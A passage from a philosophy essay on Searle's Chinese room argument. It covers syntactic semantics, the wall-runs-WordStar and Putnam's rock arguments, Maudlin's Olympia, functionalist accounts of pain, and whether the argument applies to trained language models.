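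### Understanding as links among symbols

Logic gives one reason to think that syntax could at least track meaning. Given "the customer paid or he left" and "he did not pay", a machine can write "he left" by matching shapes, and its conclusion is true whenever both premises are. As Searle explains in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), logicians have shown that, within certain limits, relations among the shapes of sentences can mirror relations among their meanings. Haugeland summed up the hope this inspired in the motto that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. However, the logical results apply to sentences that already have meanings, and do not explain where those meanings come from.

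William Rapaport goes further and holds that the right kind of syntax *is* semantics, a view he calls syntactic semantics. He argues that a person understands the word "hamburger" by linking it to other internal states, such as a concept of hamburgers and memories of how they look and taste, because hamburgers themselves are outside the head. This differs from the usual view of meaning as a relation between words and things in the world. If a computer stores both the word and the concept as symbols, the link between them is a relation between symbols, and therefore syntax.

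Rapaport worked at Buffalo on SNePS, Stuart Shapiro's program that stores knowledge as a network of linked nodes. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, he recalls being amazed that his philosophy dissertation on Alexius Meinong was directly relevant to it. Meinong had studied thoughts about things that do not exist. Such a network can have a node for Harry Potter as easily as one for Manhattan, because its nodes represent things as someone thinks of them.

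In a very small network, node A is linked to the Chinese word for hamburger. A also links to B, which represents food, and to D, which represents a bun. B links to C, which represents eating. If someone asks in Chinese whether hamburgers are for eating, the system starts from the word, follows the links from A through B to C, and answers yes. In Rapaport's view, understanding is having enough links like these and being able to use them.

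The obvious objection is that we supplied the labels "food" and "bun". The system has only four nodes and three kinds of link, and the same pattern also fits something quite different.

| Link | Read as being about hamburgers | Read as being about coats |
|---|---|---|
| A is a kind of B | A hamburger is a kind of food | A coat is a kind of clothing |
| B is for C | Food is for eating | Clothing is for wearing |
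| A has a D | A hamburger has a bun | A coat has a lining |

A defender can answer that four nodes are too few. A link representing the fact that a hamburger can be eaten only once would rule out coats, which can be worn many times. Millions of links might rule out everything but hamburgers. A critic could still assign a number to every node and interpret the links as complicated relations among those numbers. But someone could do the same with the connections in a human brain, so the possibility of such a reinterpretation can't by itself show that a network understands nothing.

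Rapaport's view is most useful as a challenge to Searle's third premise. A Chinese speaker's brain also consists of internal states that affect one another, some of which respond to the senses. Anyone who says such links are not enough for a computer to understand should say what else the speaker has. Externalists answer that she has the right connections with actual hamburgers, and Searle answers that she has a conscious mind produced by her brain. Either may be correct, but neither is true by definition.

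### The wall and WordStar

Everyone discussed so far has agreed that a computer manipulates symbols. In a March 1990 address to American philosophers in Los Angeles, Searle said that he should never have granted this. The Chinese room was supposed to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

Searle points out that if you open a computer, you find only physical states that people treat as zeros and ones. In an example of Block's, engineers assign 0 to 4 volts and 1 to 7 volts, but Block says this assignment is only a convention. They could even build the same circuit with cats straining at leashes to pull gates open.

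The convention can affect what a device computes. Suppose a device outputs 7 volts when both its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If 4 volts means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same device is an OR gate. We cannot determine which it "really" is by measuring the voltages.

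Searle says that people can make a carburettor out of brass or steel but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. Something is a computer, by contrast, just because someone can assign zeros and ones to its states, and he thinks that we can do this with anything. He claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that runs in the brain.

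If every physical system ran every computation, computational theories of the mind would be trivial. As Egan notes, saying that the brain computes would then explain nothing about thinking. This would also undermine strong AI, since a wall that ran the right program would have to understand Chinese.

Searle makes two separate claims here, that everything runs every program and that running a program always depends on an observer. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* derives the second claim from the first, so that refuting the first would also undermine the second. But Searle thinks that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the first claim, and that the second would survive.

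### Reading a lamp into a wall

A machine much simpler than WordStar is enough to test the first claim. One example is a lamp with one button and two states, off and on. Pressing the button changes the lamp's state, and otherwise the lamp stays as it is. In one run, the lamp is off at the start, comes on at the first press, and goes off at the second.

A wall's molecules are always moving, so the wall is in slightly different states at noon, 12:01 and 12:02. We can call these states W1, W2 and W3. Someone taps the wall once in each minute, and we decide to count a tap as pressing the button.

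| Time | State of the wall | What we read it as | What happens in the next minute | What the lamp's rule requires next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | W1 | Off | A tap | On |
| 12:01 | W2 | On | A tap | Off |
| 12:02 | W3 | Off | – | – |

The wall matches the lamp perfectly. But suppose nobody had tapped the wall the second time. According to the rule, the lamp would have stayed on. The wall would have been in some other state at 12:02, say W4, which isn't in our table. W4 is probably very similar to W3, since a tap has little effect on a wall, but if we therefore read it as "off", we get the wrong answer.

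We could add an entry that maps W4 to "on", but only by first working out the answer from the lamp's rule. Every further change to the taps would require another such entry. We would be doing all the computing ourselves and using the wall as a supply of states to label, whereas a real lamp stays on without anyone consulting the rule.

Hilary Putnam used the same method in 1988, in what he presented as a proof that ordinary physical objects run every simple machine of a certain kind. Chalmers (1996) examines this proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam takes an object, say a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. He counts the rock's conditions in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A and those in the other minutes as B, so the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine, ABABABA.

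### What it takes to run a program

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one history. Running a program also requires certain counterfactuals to be true, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. A system runs a given machine only if, for every rule in the machine's table, being in the rule's first state would cause the system to move to the second, even if that rule never comes into play. The rock fails because a slight change in its surroundings could have sent it into an entirely different state.

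Block made the same objection in 2002, saying that Searle ignores the counterfactuals that must be true of anything that runs a program. Haugeland added that there must be reliable ways to write and read symbols. A computer can store a letter, find it again and act on it, but a wall can't do this with an accidental pattern, so in his view the pattern isn't syntax.

The demand for counterfactuals is not enough by itself. Suppose that each tap leaves a dent in the wall. We can read an even number of dents as "off" and an odd number as "on", which gives the right answer for every possible series of taps. The dented wall does keep track of something, so this reading may seem harmless, but Chalmers shows that the trick works much more generally. He compares a machine that prints a zero whatever the input with one that prints the same zeros while working out whether each input is a prime number.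 If we give the first machine a record of its inputs and a dial with enough settings, it counts as running the second machine's program.

He therefore proposes a stricter account, in which a machine's state is a list of separate values, like the cells of a computer's memory. He calls such a machine a combinatorial state automaton. A physical system implements one only if each cell corresponds to a different region of the system and the regions affect one another as the rules for the cells require. WordStar, for example, has to keep track of both the text and the position of the cursor. If we changed only the cursor's position, the next letter we typed would appear somewhere else in the text. For a wall to run WordStar, changing one of its regions would have to affect the others in the corresponding way, and Chalmers thinks it almost certain that no wall meets this condition.

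One could still cheat by making every region keep a record of all the others. With only three regions, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No such system could exist in our universe. Chalmers still regards its possibility as a flaw in his definition, because the system seems to have the wrong causal structure. He suggests extra conditions that might exclude it but doesn't work them out.

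### Whether computing requires an interpreter

Searle expected an answer like this. He says that stricter definitions of computation might require causal relations among a program's states, or a mechanism that people can control. He thinks these requirements don't help, because something computes only if someone gives it a computational interpretation. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not function as chairs unless someone used or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, we might find a pattern in Searle's brain with the same structure as a run of the text editor vi, but that alone would not make it a computation.

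This reply helps Searle's opponents, because if a brain can have the causal pattern of a program whether or not anyone interprets it, supporters of strong AI can say that they meant this pattern by "a running program". If Searle reserves the word "computation" for patterns that someone uses, they could give up the word and claim that the pattern is enough for a mind. He would deny this too, but he would need another argument to show that it is false.

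Chalmers agrees that observers have some choice in how they describe a computer. A single computer can run several programs at once, and we can describe it in terms of whichever one interests us. Similarly, the same device can be an AND gate under one convention and an OR gate under another. But whether a machine fits a given description of a program is an objective question, just as a table's length doesn't depend on us even though we choose whether to measure it in inches or centimetres.

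Searle also argues that computational theories of the brain tacitly rely on a homunculus, a little man in the head who uses the brain to compute. David Marr's theory, for example, treats vision as turning the retinal image into a description of the scene, and Searle asks who reads the description. His opponents usually respond by breaking the work down into simpler and simpler steps until no step requires intelligence. A machine might multiply six by eight by repeated addition, and add by changing zeros and ones. Searle answers that even the simplest step needs someone to treat a voltage as a one.

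The biologist John Maynard Smith gave a good reply in a 1990 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. His example is a computer that drives a car. It has to detect the patterns on a screen that correspond to a car approaching on the wrong side of the road, and slam on the brakes when it finds one. In this example, a state has its role because of what it responds to and what it causes, so no homunculus is needed to read a description.

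Maynard Smith also rejected the idea that anything we can describe computationally is a computer. He wrote that a computer can simulate digestion, but you can't use the digestive tract to simulate aeroplanes or the weather.

### Maudlin's Olympia machine

The counterfactual account deals with the wall, but it creates a difficulty about consciousness. Maudlin brought it out with his computer made of buckets of water, which he called Olympia. In simplified form, his thought experiment goes like this:

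1. Suppose that a machine runs a program on a certain input, and that this produces an experience. We record every step of the run.
2. We build Olympia to repeat these steps. An arm moves along a row of troughs and fills or empties each one as the record requires. Like a music box, Olympia would do the same thing whatever the input was, so it does not run the program.
3. We attach copies of the original machine, which will take over if the water is ever at a different level from the one in the record. Olympia would now respond correctly to any input, so it does run the program.
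4. We start Olympia with the original input. The water is always at the recorded level, and the copies never move.
5. We jam the copies and repeat the run. Olympia no longer runs the program, although the arm and the water do exactly what they did before.

If the experience depended on running the program, Olympia would have it in the fourth step and lose it in the fifth. But the two steps differ only in parts that weren't doing anything. It is hard to believe that jamming an idle machine could end an experience. If Olympia instead has the experience in both steps, or in neither, then experience does not depend on whether a system runs the program.

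One way out is to drop the demand for counterfactuals and count only the actual sequence of states, but this brings back the problem of the wall. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) gives up Putnam's claim that every open physical system runs every machine of the relevant kind. He argues only that, over a limited time, every such system goes through the trace of a single run. If a trace is enough for experience, there are experiences in walls and rocks. Bishop takes this as a reason to deny that computation produces experience at all. The argument is called "Dancing with Pixies", and he uses it alongside the Chinese room in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (2020).

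Another response is to accept, as Chalmers does, that idle parts matter to whether a system has a mind. He says that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but neither would be a cognitive system, because neither could have done anything else. He admits that Maudlin's argument needs a detailed treatment of its own, which he does not give there.

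Chalmers's answer is more convincing for understanding than for experience. Suppose someone disabled every part of a Chinese speaker's brain that she wasn't using to answer one particular question. She would answer it just as before, but we would have good reason to deny that she still understood Chinese, because she could no longer answer anything else. Understanding a language seems to consist partly in what one would say if asked other questions. Whether someone is in pain now doesn't seem to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. So Olympia is a serious problem for the claim that a program could feel pain, but much less of a problem for the claim that a program could understand a story.

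### Whether Searle can hold both arguments

In his argument from premises, Searle assumes that computers run programs and concludes that strong AI is false. In his argument about the wall, he concludes instead that there is no fact of the matter about whether the brain is a digital computer. He says the claim that it is one "does not get up to the level of falsehood", because it has no clear sense. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he was a little more cautious and said only that nobody had yet given the claim a clear sense. He also wrote there that the new point was different from the Chinese room argument but a natural extension of it.

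Searle can consistently say that nothing runs a program by its physics alone and that running a program is not sufficient for a mind. Even if a physical system were intrinsically running a program, he can argue, it would not understand anything just because of that. A lawyer can likewise argue that her client never signed a contract, and that if he did, he kept to it.

Searle says that a person who consciously follows rules, as the operator in the room does, really has a program level, because his following the rules explains what he does, whereas an electronic computer only behaves as if it followed rules. If this is right, the operator runs the program in a fuller sense than any computer could, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. But the operator and the computer are then less alike than the original argument suggested, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about one from the other.

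Chalmers uses his account of running a program to draw the opposite conclusion about the room. He says that the room could contain a mind besides the operator's, because the marks on the operator's papers would have changed differently if the questions had been different. His account makes clear what it means for the papers to run a program, but we need a separate reason to believe that a mind results.

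If the argument about the wall succeeded, it would give Searle a reason to reject strong AI that didn't depend on anyone's judgment about the room. An observer must already have a mind to interpret anything. If programs existed only relative to observers, having a mind could not consist in running a program, just as the ability to value things could not consist in having money. But the argument works only if running a program requires an observer, and the lamp suggests that it doesn't. The lamp goes off when someone presses the button a second time, even if nobody has ever thought of it as a machine with two states.

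## Whether a program could feel a pain in the thumb

Maudlin's Olympia thought experiment is a bigger problem for the claim that programs can feel than for the claim that they can understand. In 1980 Searle saw no great difference between feeling and understanding. When people said it would be very hard to get computers to feel pain or fall in love, he answered that love and pain are neither harder nor easier than cognition. He thought a program could simulate all three without producing any of them. But feeling pain in a thumb differs from understanding a story about hamburgers in ways that affect both his argument and the replies to it.

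### How pain differs from understanding

Understanding is always of something, such as a sentence or a joke, but a pain need not be about anything. If you hit your thumb with a hammer, the throbbing isn't true or false, and a baby can feel it without any idea of what a thumb is. Some philosophers hold that a pain represents damage to the body, which would give it content of a sort. But hurting seems to involve more than representing damage, since a doctor can see a broken thumb on an X-ray without feeling pain.

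If the throbbing has no meaning, Searle's argument from axioms doesn't apply to it, because the axioms are about meaning. They could all be true and a computer could still be in pain. To rule this out, Searle needs the further premise that syntax is not sufficient for feeling. The robot reply also loses much of its appeal. A camera might help to connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, but a pain doesn't seem to need a connection with anything, since people who have lost an arm can feel pain in the missing thumb.

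Pain also seems to be present just when someone feels it. An amputee may be wrong about having a thumb, but he isn't wrong that it hurts. Understanding is different, since you can be sure that you understand the word "livid" and later find out that you had it wrong. Mandik, in *Robot Pain*, distinguishes the third-person aspects of pain, which are our evidence that someone else is suffering, from the first-person aspects, which are how the pain appears to the person who has it. He asks whether a robot could have pains in the first-person sense, which a convincing scream would not settle.

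### The functionalist account of pain

According to functionalists, the pain in your thumb is the state that a hammer blow causes and that makes you pull your hand away, swear and look for ice. The pain does not always have these effects, because what it does also depends on what you want and believe. For example, you may keep a straight face to impress a friend, or keep hold of a baby you are carrying. Functionalists therefore define pains, desires and beliefs together, by their places in one network of causes and effects.

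Hilary Putnam gave this theory its computational form in the 1960s, with pain as his standard example. Different hardware can run the same Turing machine, and different kinds of animal can have the same psychological state. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026), Putnam thought the best explanation of both facts was that a Turing machine specifies the functional states that make up a mind.

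A simple program can satisfy a crude version of the functionalist definition of pain. Suppose a program controls a mechanical arm and has two states, "calm" and "sore". A knock on the arm switches it from calm to sore. While sore, it prints "ouch", draws the arm back and refuses other tasks, and after ten minutes without a knock it returns to calm. Knocks cause the sore state, which in turn causes complaints and withdrawal, but hardly anyone would say that it hurts. A functionalist can answer that the program has no plans for the pain to interrupt and no fear of hammers for it to strengthen. We could add these, and the state's role would become more like that of a human pain. But a critic can fairly ask why adding more causes and effects should ever make it hurt.

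In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis described two imaginary cases that are hard to cover with a single definition of pain. A Martian reacts to injury just as we do, though his insides are nothing like ours, and it seems wrong to deny that he is in pain. A madman has the same brain state that other people have when they are in pain, but it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis thought the madman was in pain too. He proposed that pain is whatever state normally fills the role of pain in a creature's own species. This covers both cases, but it means that whether the madman's state is a pain depends partly on what goes on in other people's heads.

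### Office workers and telephones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniel Dennett's summary of a thought experiment that Lawrence Davis presented at MIT in 1974. Davis lets functionalists choose any theory of pain they like, then implements it with offices, telephone lines and staff. Suppose the offices are inside a giant robot and a hammer lands on its thumb. A telephone rings on the fourth floor, a clerk fills in a form, and the clerk's call sets off others, until one office pulls back the arm and another makes the robot howl. If the theory is true, the clerks' work puts the robot in pain as real as ours, even if the clerks are thinking about something else.

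In Ned Block's version, every citizen of China gets a list of telephone numbers. Certain citizens call the numbers on their lists, and anyone whose telephone rings then calls the numbers on their own. Nobody has to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists reproduce the pattern in which neurons trigger one another in a person who is in pain. Block asked whether the population as a whole could plausibly be in pain while no citizen felt any.

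Functionalists could deny that the telephone network copies a brain. China had fewer than a billion people in 1978, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each citizen would have to do the work of about ninety neurons. But a mouse has only about 70 million neurons, and most people think mice feel pain. If the population of China could reproduce the activity in a mouse's brain, the same problem would arise.

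They could also add a rule that nothing with a mind can have parts with minds of their own. This would exclude both the robot and the nation, but the rule has little else to recommend it. If biologists discovered that neurons have faint experiences, as in Cole's thought experiment, we would not conclude that nobody had ever felt a pain in the thumb.

A functionalist's most consistent answer is to accept that the robot and the nation would be in pain. The clerks feel nothing when the hammer lands, but your neurons presumably don't feel anything either. We also can't really picture a billion people making calls in a pattern as complicated as a brain's, so our disbelief may be weak evidence that the nation would feel nothing.

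This answer weakens a reason for denying that the nation could be in pain, but gives no reason to think the nation would be in pain. With the Chinese room, the functionalist can at least point out that the system answers questions, and many people think understanding is partly the ability to do such things. Davis's robot can pull its arm back and howl, but these are the third-person aspects of pain.

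### Numbing the operator

Mandik adapts the Chinese room to pain. He first puts the room in the head of a large robot, where the operator's rules make the robot behave as if it had a sprained ankle. The systems reply still applies, since the pain might belong to the whole robot, so Mandik turns to a version of Searle's memorizing answer. In this version, Searle memorizes a program for behaving like someone in pain and takes drugs that prevent him from feeling pain but leave him awake. When he sees a hammer hit his thumb, he can work out the right response and yell, so he could pass a Turing test for being in pain.

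Mandik sets out the argument in premises, which come to this:

1. If robots can feel pain, there is some program that would put anyone who ran it in pain, solely because they ran it.
2. Searle can run any program without its seeming to him that he is in pain.
3. If it doesn't seem to someone that he is in pain, he is not in pain.
4. Searle can therefore run any program without thereby being in pain, and so robots can't feel pain.

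Mandik thinks the Chinese room improves on Leibniz's mill, because Searle puts himself in the machine's place instead of inspecting it from outside. But Mandik finds the third premise the most questionable part of the argument.

People may sometimes be in pain without noticing it. A footballer may notice a broken thumb only after the match, and a headache can seem to disappear during a good film and return afterwards. But Mandik is asking about pain that someone consciously feels, and unnoticed pain is at best a doubtful example of that.

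The argument's success may depend on what "seem" means. If it means that Searle feels pain, the third premise is trivially true of felt pain, but a computationalist denies the second, because they think the right program *would* make someone feel pain, perhaps even someone who had taken Searle's drugs. If it means only that Searle would judge or say that he was in pain, the second premise is easier to accept, but the third is harder, since people can misjudge their own experience.

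Even if the argument shows that Searle feels nothing, the program might have created a virtual mind that is in pain. This is harder to believe than that it created one that understands Chinese, because it means someone could be in agony in Searle's head without his noticing. It is still possible, since a second living brain inside a man's body could presumably have a headache that the man didn't feel. Searle feels nothing because of the drugs, so his lack of pain is not evidence about a mind that doesn't depend on his sensitivity to pain.

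Mandik argues for the opposite conclusion with a thought experiment about operations that replace a man's neurons with chips. He calls the original man NaturalPete and the result RobotPete. He asks us to imagine having these operations ourselves while it continues to seem to us that we are in pain. If it still seems to RobotPete that his thumb hurts, then it hurts, and a robot can feel pain.

This argument relies on the converse of the third premise: if it seems to someone that he is in pain, he *is* in pain. Mandik suggests that this difference affects how likely each argument is to be sound. The converse looks more plausible, because we can imagine someone overlooking a pain, but can hardly imagine someone feeling his thumb throb and being wrong that it hurts.

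Searle can respond as he could about the patient's understanding. He can say that the operations guarantee only that RobotPete will *say* his thumb hurts, or he can attribute any pain RobotPete feels to the chips. An ordinary computer simulating the same brain would run the right program without these chips, so RobotPete's pain would not by itself show that the brain simulator reply is right.

### Bishop's argument about rocks

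Bishop attacks the same claim without relying on anyone's report of how things seem. Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can’t Feel Pain*, begins with researchers at Essex and Bristol who had received about £500,000 to work towards a conscious robot, Cronos. He argues that if running a program could make such a robot conscious, rocks and grass would be conscious too. Applied to a robot with a hurt thumb, his reasoning goes like this:

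1. Suppose that a robot feels pain for ten seconds because of the program it is running. We record everything its sensors send to the program during that time.
2. A program can normally go different ways depending on its input. Once the input is fixed, there is only one way for it to go. Bishop uses a machine of Turing's that steps through three states and has a brake. With the brake off for two clicks, it goes from state 1 to 2 to 3, and with the brake on it stays in state 1.
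3. Putnam read a machine's states into the successive conditions of a rock, and we can do the same with the program's fixed series. Gravity and electromagnetic signals keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
4. With a suitable table, a rock goes through the same ten-second series of states as the robot. If that series is enough for pain, the rock is in pain.

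Bishop considers the conclusion absurd, so he infers that the program did not make the robot feel pain. Someone who believes that everything has experiences could accept the conclusion instead.

Chalmers replies that the rock lacks the right counterfactuals. Conscious Entities' *a new light on computation* (2012) explains why this requirement is attractive. If you see a red square, your experience should depend on its being a red square and not a blue circle. Similarly, if the hammer had missed, the robot would have gone into a different state, while the rock would have changed in much the same way.

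Bishop answers by changing the robot gradually. Wherever its program says "if the thumb sensor reads high, do A, otherwise do B", and the recorded reading is high, he replaces the instruction with "do A". After enough changes, the robot can only repeat one series of steps, the same ones it took before with the recorded input. If the pain disappeared during these changes, it must have depended on instructions that the robot never reached, and Bishop agrees with Maudlin that idle parts can't affect what a system feels.

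At a conference in 2006, Ron Chrisley objected that the two robots don't do quite the same things. The original robot has to check the sensor before it does A, and the altered one skips the check. So the change removes something that happened during the run, and Maudlin's principle about idle parts doesn't apply.

Bishop replies that a check can't matter if its result is already settled. Compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, often remove such checks to save time. If a programmer writes "if 11 is greater than 10, do A", the compiler may produce just "do A". If such checks did matter, a robot's feelings could depend on which compiler its makers used, which would be strange.

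This is convincing for checks that could never come out differently, but the check on the thumb sensor could, because the hammer might miss. A compiler therefore has to leave it in. Only someone who already knew what would happen in those ten seconds could remove it. Chrisley can therefore say that ordinary compilers don't affect feelings, and that Bishop's alterations differ from what those compilers do.

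Bishop also compares robots that look at a red card. One has a working sensor, while another has a faulty sensor that always registers red. Both run the same instructions on the same readings. The fault seems unlikely to remove an experience, just as a damaged nerve that never stops firing can still cause pain. But Chalmers doesn't need the sensor to respond to the world. He can require that the program would have responded differently to a different reading, which is true of both robots and false of the rock.

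The altered robot also differs greatly from the rock. It still has separate parts that store readings and pass signals to one another. The rock matches the robot only through our table, and we would have to do all the computing ourselves to write that table, as with the lamp and the wall. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* rejects arguments of this kind on grounds of computational complexity, the study of how much work a computation takes.

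Bishop could reply, correctly, that pain shouldn't depend on how hard it is for someone else to describe it. But it doesn't follow that every pattern we can describe is equally real. A computationalist can hold that pain depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and deny that a bare series of states is enough. Bishop's argument is therefore strongest against computationalists who think that only the series matters. Those who also require that the system would have behaved differently given different inputs avoid the objection about the rock, but they still face Maudlin's objection that this makes pain depend on parts that stay idle.

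Bishop and Nasuto repeat the argument and add that a theory fails to explain consciousness if it can't distinguish conscious systems from rocks. They propose that consciousness depends on metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing maintains itself, though they allow that people might build something artificial with the right kind of organization. Their proposal fits pain rather well, since an injury can threaten an animal's survival, whereas a broken robot arm may matter only to the robot's owner. It explains why an animal would need to detect and avoid damage. However, a functionalist could ask why metabolism should make damage hurt, just as Searle asks why running a program should.

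### From understanding to consciousness

In 1980, Searle's stated conclusion was about intentionality, but by 2010 he was saying the Chinese room had shown that running a program is "not by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the original argument does not directly support this change.

The man in the room is conscious the whole time. He sees the marks and probably gets bored. So he is an example of running the program without understanding Chinese, but not of running it without consciousness. At most, he lacks the particular experience of understanding Chinese. In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Bishop tries to illustrate this lack by comparing the same joke in Chinese and in English. The man may give a suitable answer to the Chinese joke, but only the English one makes him laugh.

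Searle connects the two conclusions by tying understanding to consciousness. As Chalmers noted, Searle's later writings treat consciousness as the real issue. But if understanding requires consciousness, it follows only that a system without consciousness understands nothing, not that a system without understanding has no consciousness. A dog that understands no Chinese can still feel pain in its paw. The encyclopedia similarly suggests that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language. Even if Searle is right about the Chinese stories, he needs a separate argument to show that programs can't feel pain.

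The philosopher Terry Horgan defends the connection and thinks the real moral of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires inner states with a felt character. This is somewhat plausible, because a sentence in your own language sounds different from one in a language you don't know, even when they are equally loud and clear, and the difference seems to be part of what it is like to understand. On Horgan's view, the symbols in a machine that never felt anything would have no meaning of their own.

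Dennett charges that this confuses meaning with awareness of meaning. You don't stop knowing what "hamburger" means when you fall asleep, and you can read a page of instructions and follow them correctly without noticing any special feeling. People can also have the feeling without the understanding, as when a proof seems perfectly clear until someone asks them to explain it. Horgan could answer that a sleeping person counts as understanding only because she could wake up and have the relevant thoughts. This is reasonable, but it makes understanding depend on what someone could consciously think and doesn't explain why a machine without feeling couldn't have states that meant something.

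Dennett can't make the same charge about a hurt thumb, because there is no obvious difference between the pain and the feeling of it. A critic of Searle can explain how a state means *kiwi* by describing what causes it and what it does, without yet explaining awareness. But to explain pain, the critic also has to explain how it feels.

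## Whether the argument reaches trained language models

In 1980 Searle had to imagine a program that answered questions as well as a native speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 language models could write poems and college essays and pass law school admission and bar exams. These models work so differently from Schank's programs, which answered questions about stories, that some of Searle's critics think his argument does not apply to them.

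### From text to numbers and back

A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes the main steps. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has a number in a fixed list. Suppose "hamburger" is number 4,812. This number is only a label, so the model replaces it with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. "Hamburger" would be close to "sandwich" and far from "Tuesday".

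The model then adjusts each vector to fit its context through a mechanism called attention. Schüle's example is the word "play", which needs a different vector in "the children play" than in "theatrical play". Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and "play" starts as (0, 2), "children" as (4, 0) and "theatrical" as (−4, 0). The model compares "play" with the word before it and gives that word a share of, say, one quarter. The weighted average of the two words' vectors is (1, 1.5) after "children" and (−1, 1.5) after "theatrical", so "play" now has a different vector in each phrase. A real model also multiplies the vectors by learned numbers, called weights or parameters, before and after this step, and it repeats the process in many layers.

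After the last layer, the model gives every token in its list a score. Suppose that after "The customer ate the", the scores are 3 for "hamburger", 1 for "menu" and 0 for "waiter", and that there are no other tokens. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. The probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The model also assigns a probability to every possible text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For "the cat sat", it is P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat), where the bar means "given".

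During training, the program hides the next word of a real text, calculates how probable each possible word is, and changes each weight slightly to make the hidden word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright compared the process to evolution by trial and error, except that a technique called backpropagation makes the changes much better than random. He finds the outcome amazing because "nobody tells it what the meaning of words is". Companies usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

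| | Schank's SAM | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules come from | Programmers wrote the restaurant script | Training set the weights |
| How it stores the fact that diners eat before they pay | As the order of two events in the script | Across many weights, none of which stands for eating |
| How symbols are related | Only by the links that programmers put in | Also by distances between vectors |
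| What someone running it by hand would do | Match and copy marks | Multiply and add numbers |

A language model is not a giant phrasebook like Block's lookup table. Schüle notes that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, modelling every ten-word sequence separately could take 10⁵⁰ numbers. Neural networks need far fewer because similar words have similar vectors, so training on a sentence about a sandwich also affects how the model handles one about a hamburger.

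### Working through a model by hand

Searle's operator could still run such a model by hand, though very slowly, and the slowness matters no more than it did in the original room. He would need a ledger of weights, a list of tokens, scratch paper and a table of random numbers for picking each token. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a small model with one billion weights needs about two billion operations per token. At one operation a second, without sleep, he would take about 63 years per token, and around 7,600 years to process a question of 20 tokens and produce an answer of 100.

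At the end, the operator would hand out a sensible answer in Chinese about a hamburger, and he would know only that he had done a lot of arithmetic.

The same model handles English, which changes Searle's comparison between the two languages. If the people outside send in an English question as token numbers, the operator won't understand this exchange either, even though he speaks English, because he sees 4,812 and not "hamburger". Searle could say that this strengthens his argument, since the calculation doesn't produce understanding even in a man who knows the language. A critic could reply that the man fails to understand only because he can't recognise the words behind the numbers, and that this is no evidence about the rest of the system.

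The man in the room could also train the model by hand, which would take roughly three times as much work per token as running it. He would start with a billion random numbers, calculate a guess, compare it with the real next token and adjust every number. Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, contrasts the man in the room, who has a manual, with a model that starts without one and so "has to develop something like understanding". But a man who trained the model from scratch would also start without a manual. By the end he would have produced one but still couldn't read Chinese, so any understanding that training develops wouldn't be his.

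### What learned weights change

Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the Chinese room is persuasive because it relies on a picture of AI that was accurate in 1980. In that picture, a designer writes the rules in advance, the symbols have no relations except those in the rulebook, and the system has no access to what kind of processing it is doing. Kim contrasts this with the trolley problem, where the choice between letting five people die and causing one death stays the same if we replace the trolley with a self-driving car. If we replace the rulebook with a trained network, Kim thinks, our intuition about the room loses its support.

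Someone who makes this replacement may well still have the intuition that the man understands nothing. The intuition that nothing else in the room understands is less secure, because the ledger now contains a billion numbers whose joint effect nobody can work out by inspection, rather than a list of instructions that we can imagine reading through. Kim says explicitly that this does not show Searle's conclusion to be false.

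Training a language model, rather than writing its rules by hand, does not affect Searle's first premise, that programs are formal. He never required that a person write the program. The operator in the room can multiply 0.3 by 1.7 without knowing how either number relates to the meaning of the Chinese text. Searle had already applied his argument to neural networks in 1990 with the Chinese gym. A language model's weights also usually stay the same while people are using it, and in that respect they are as static as the original rulebook.

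Learning affects the argument for the third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Searle said that any meaning in a computer's symbols comes from the programmers and the users. This was plausible for SAM, because somebody at Yale decided which symbol would stand for paying. But nobody decided what most of a language model's internal states would stand for. Researchers have to find out by experiment, and they can be wrong. Searle can still say that the users supply the meaning, but he can no longer say that the programmers do.

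### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, which argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because text contains only expressions. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language.

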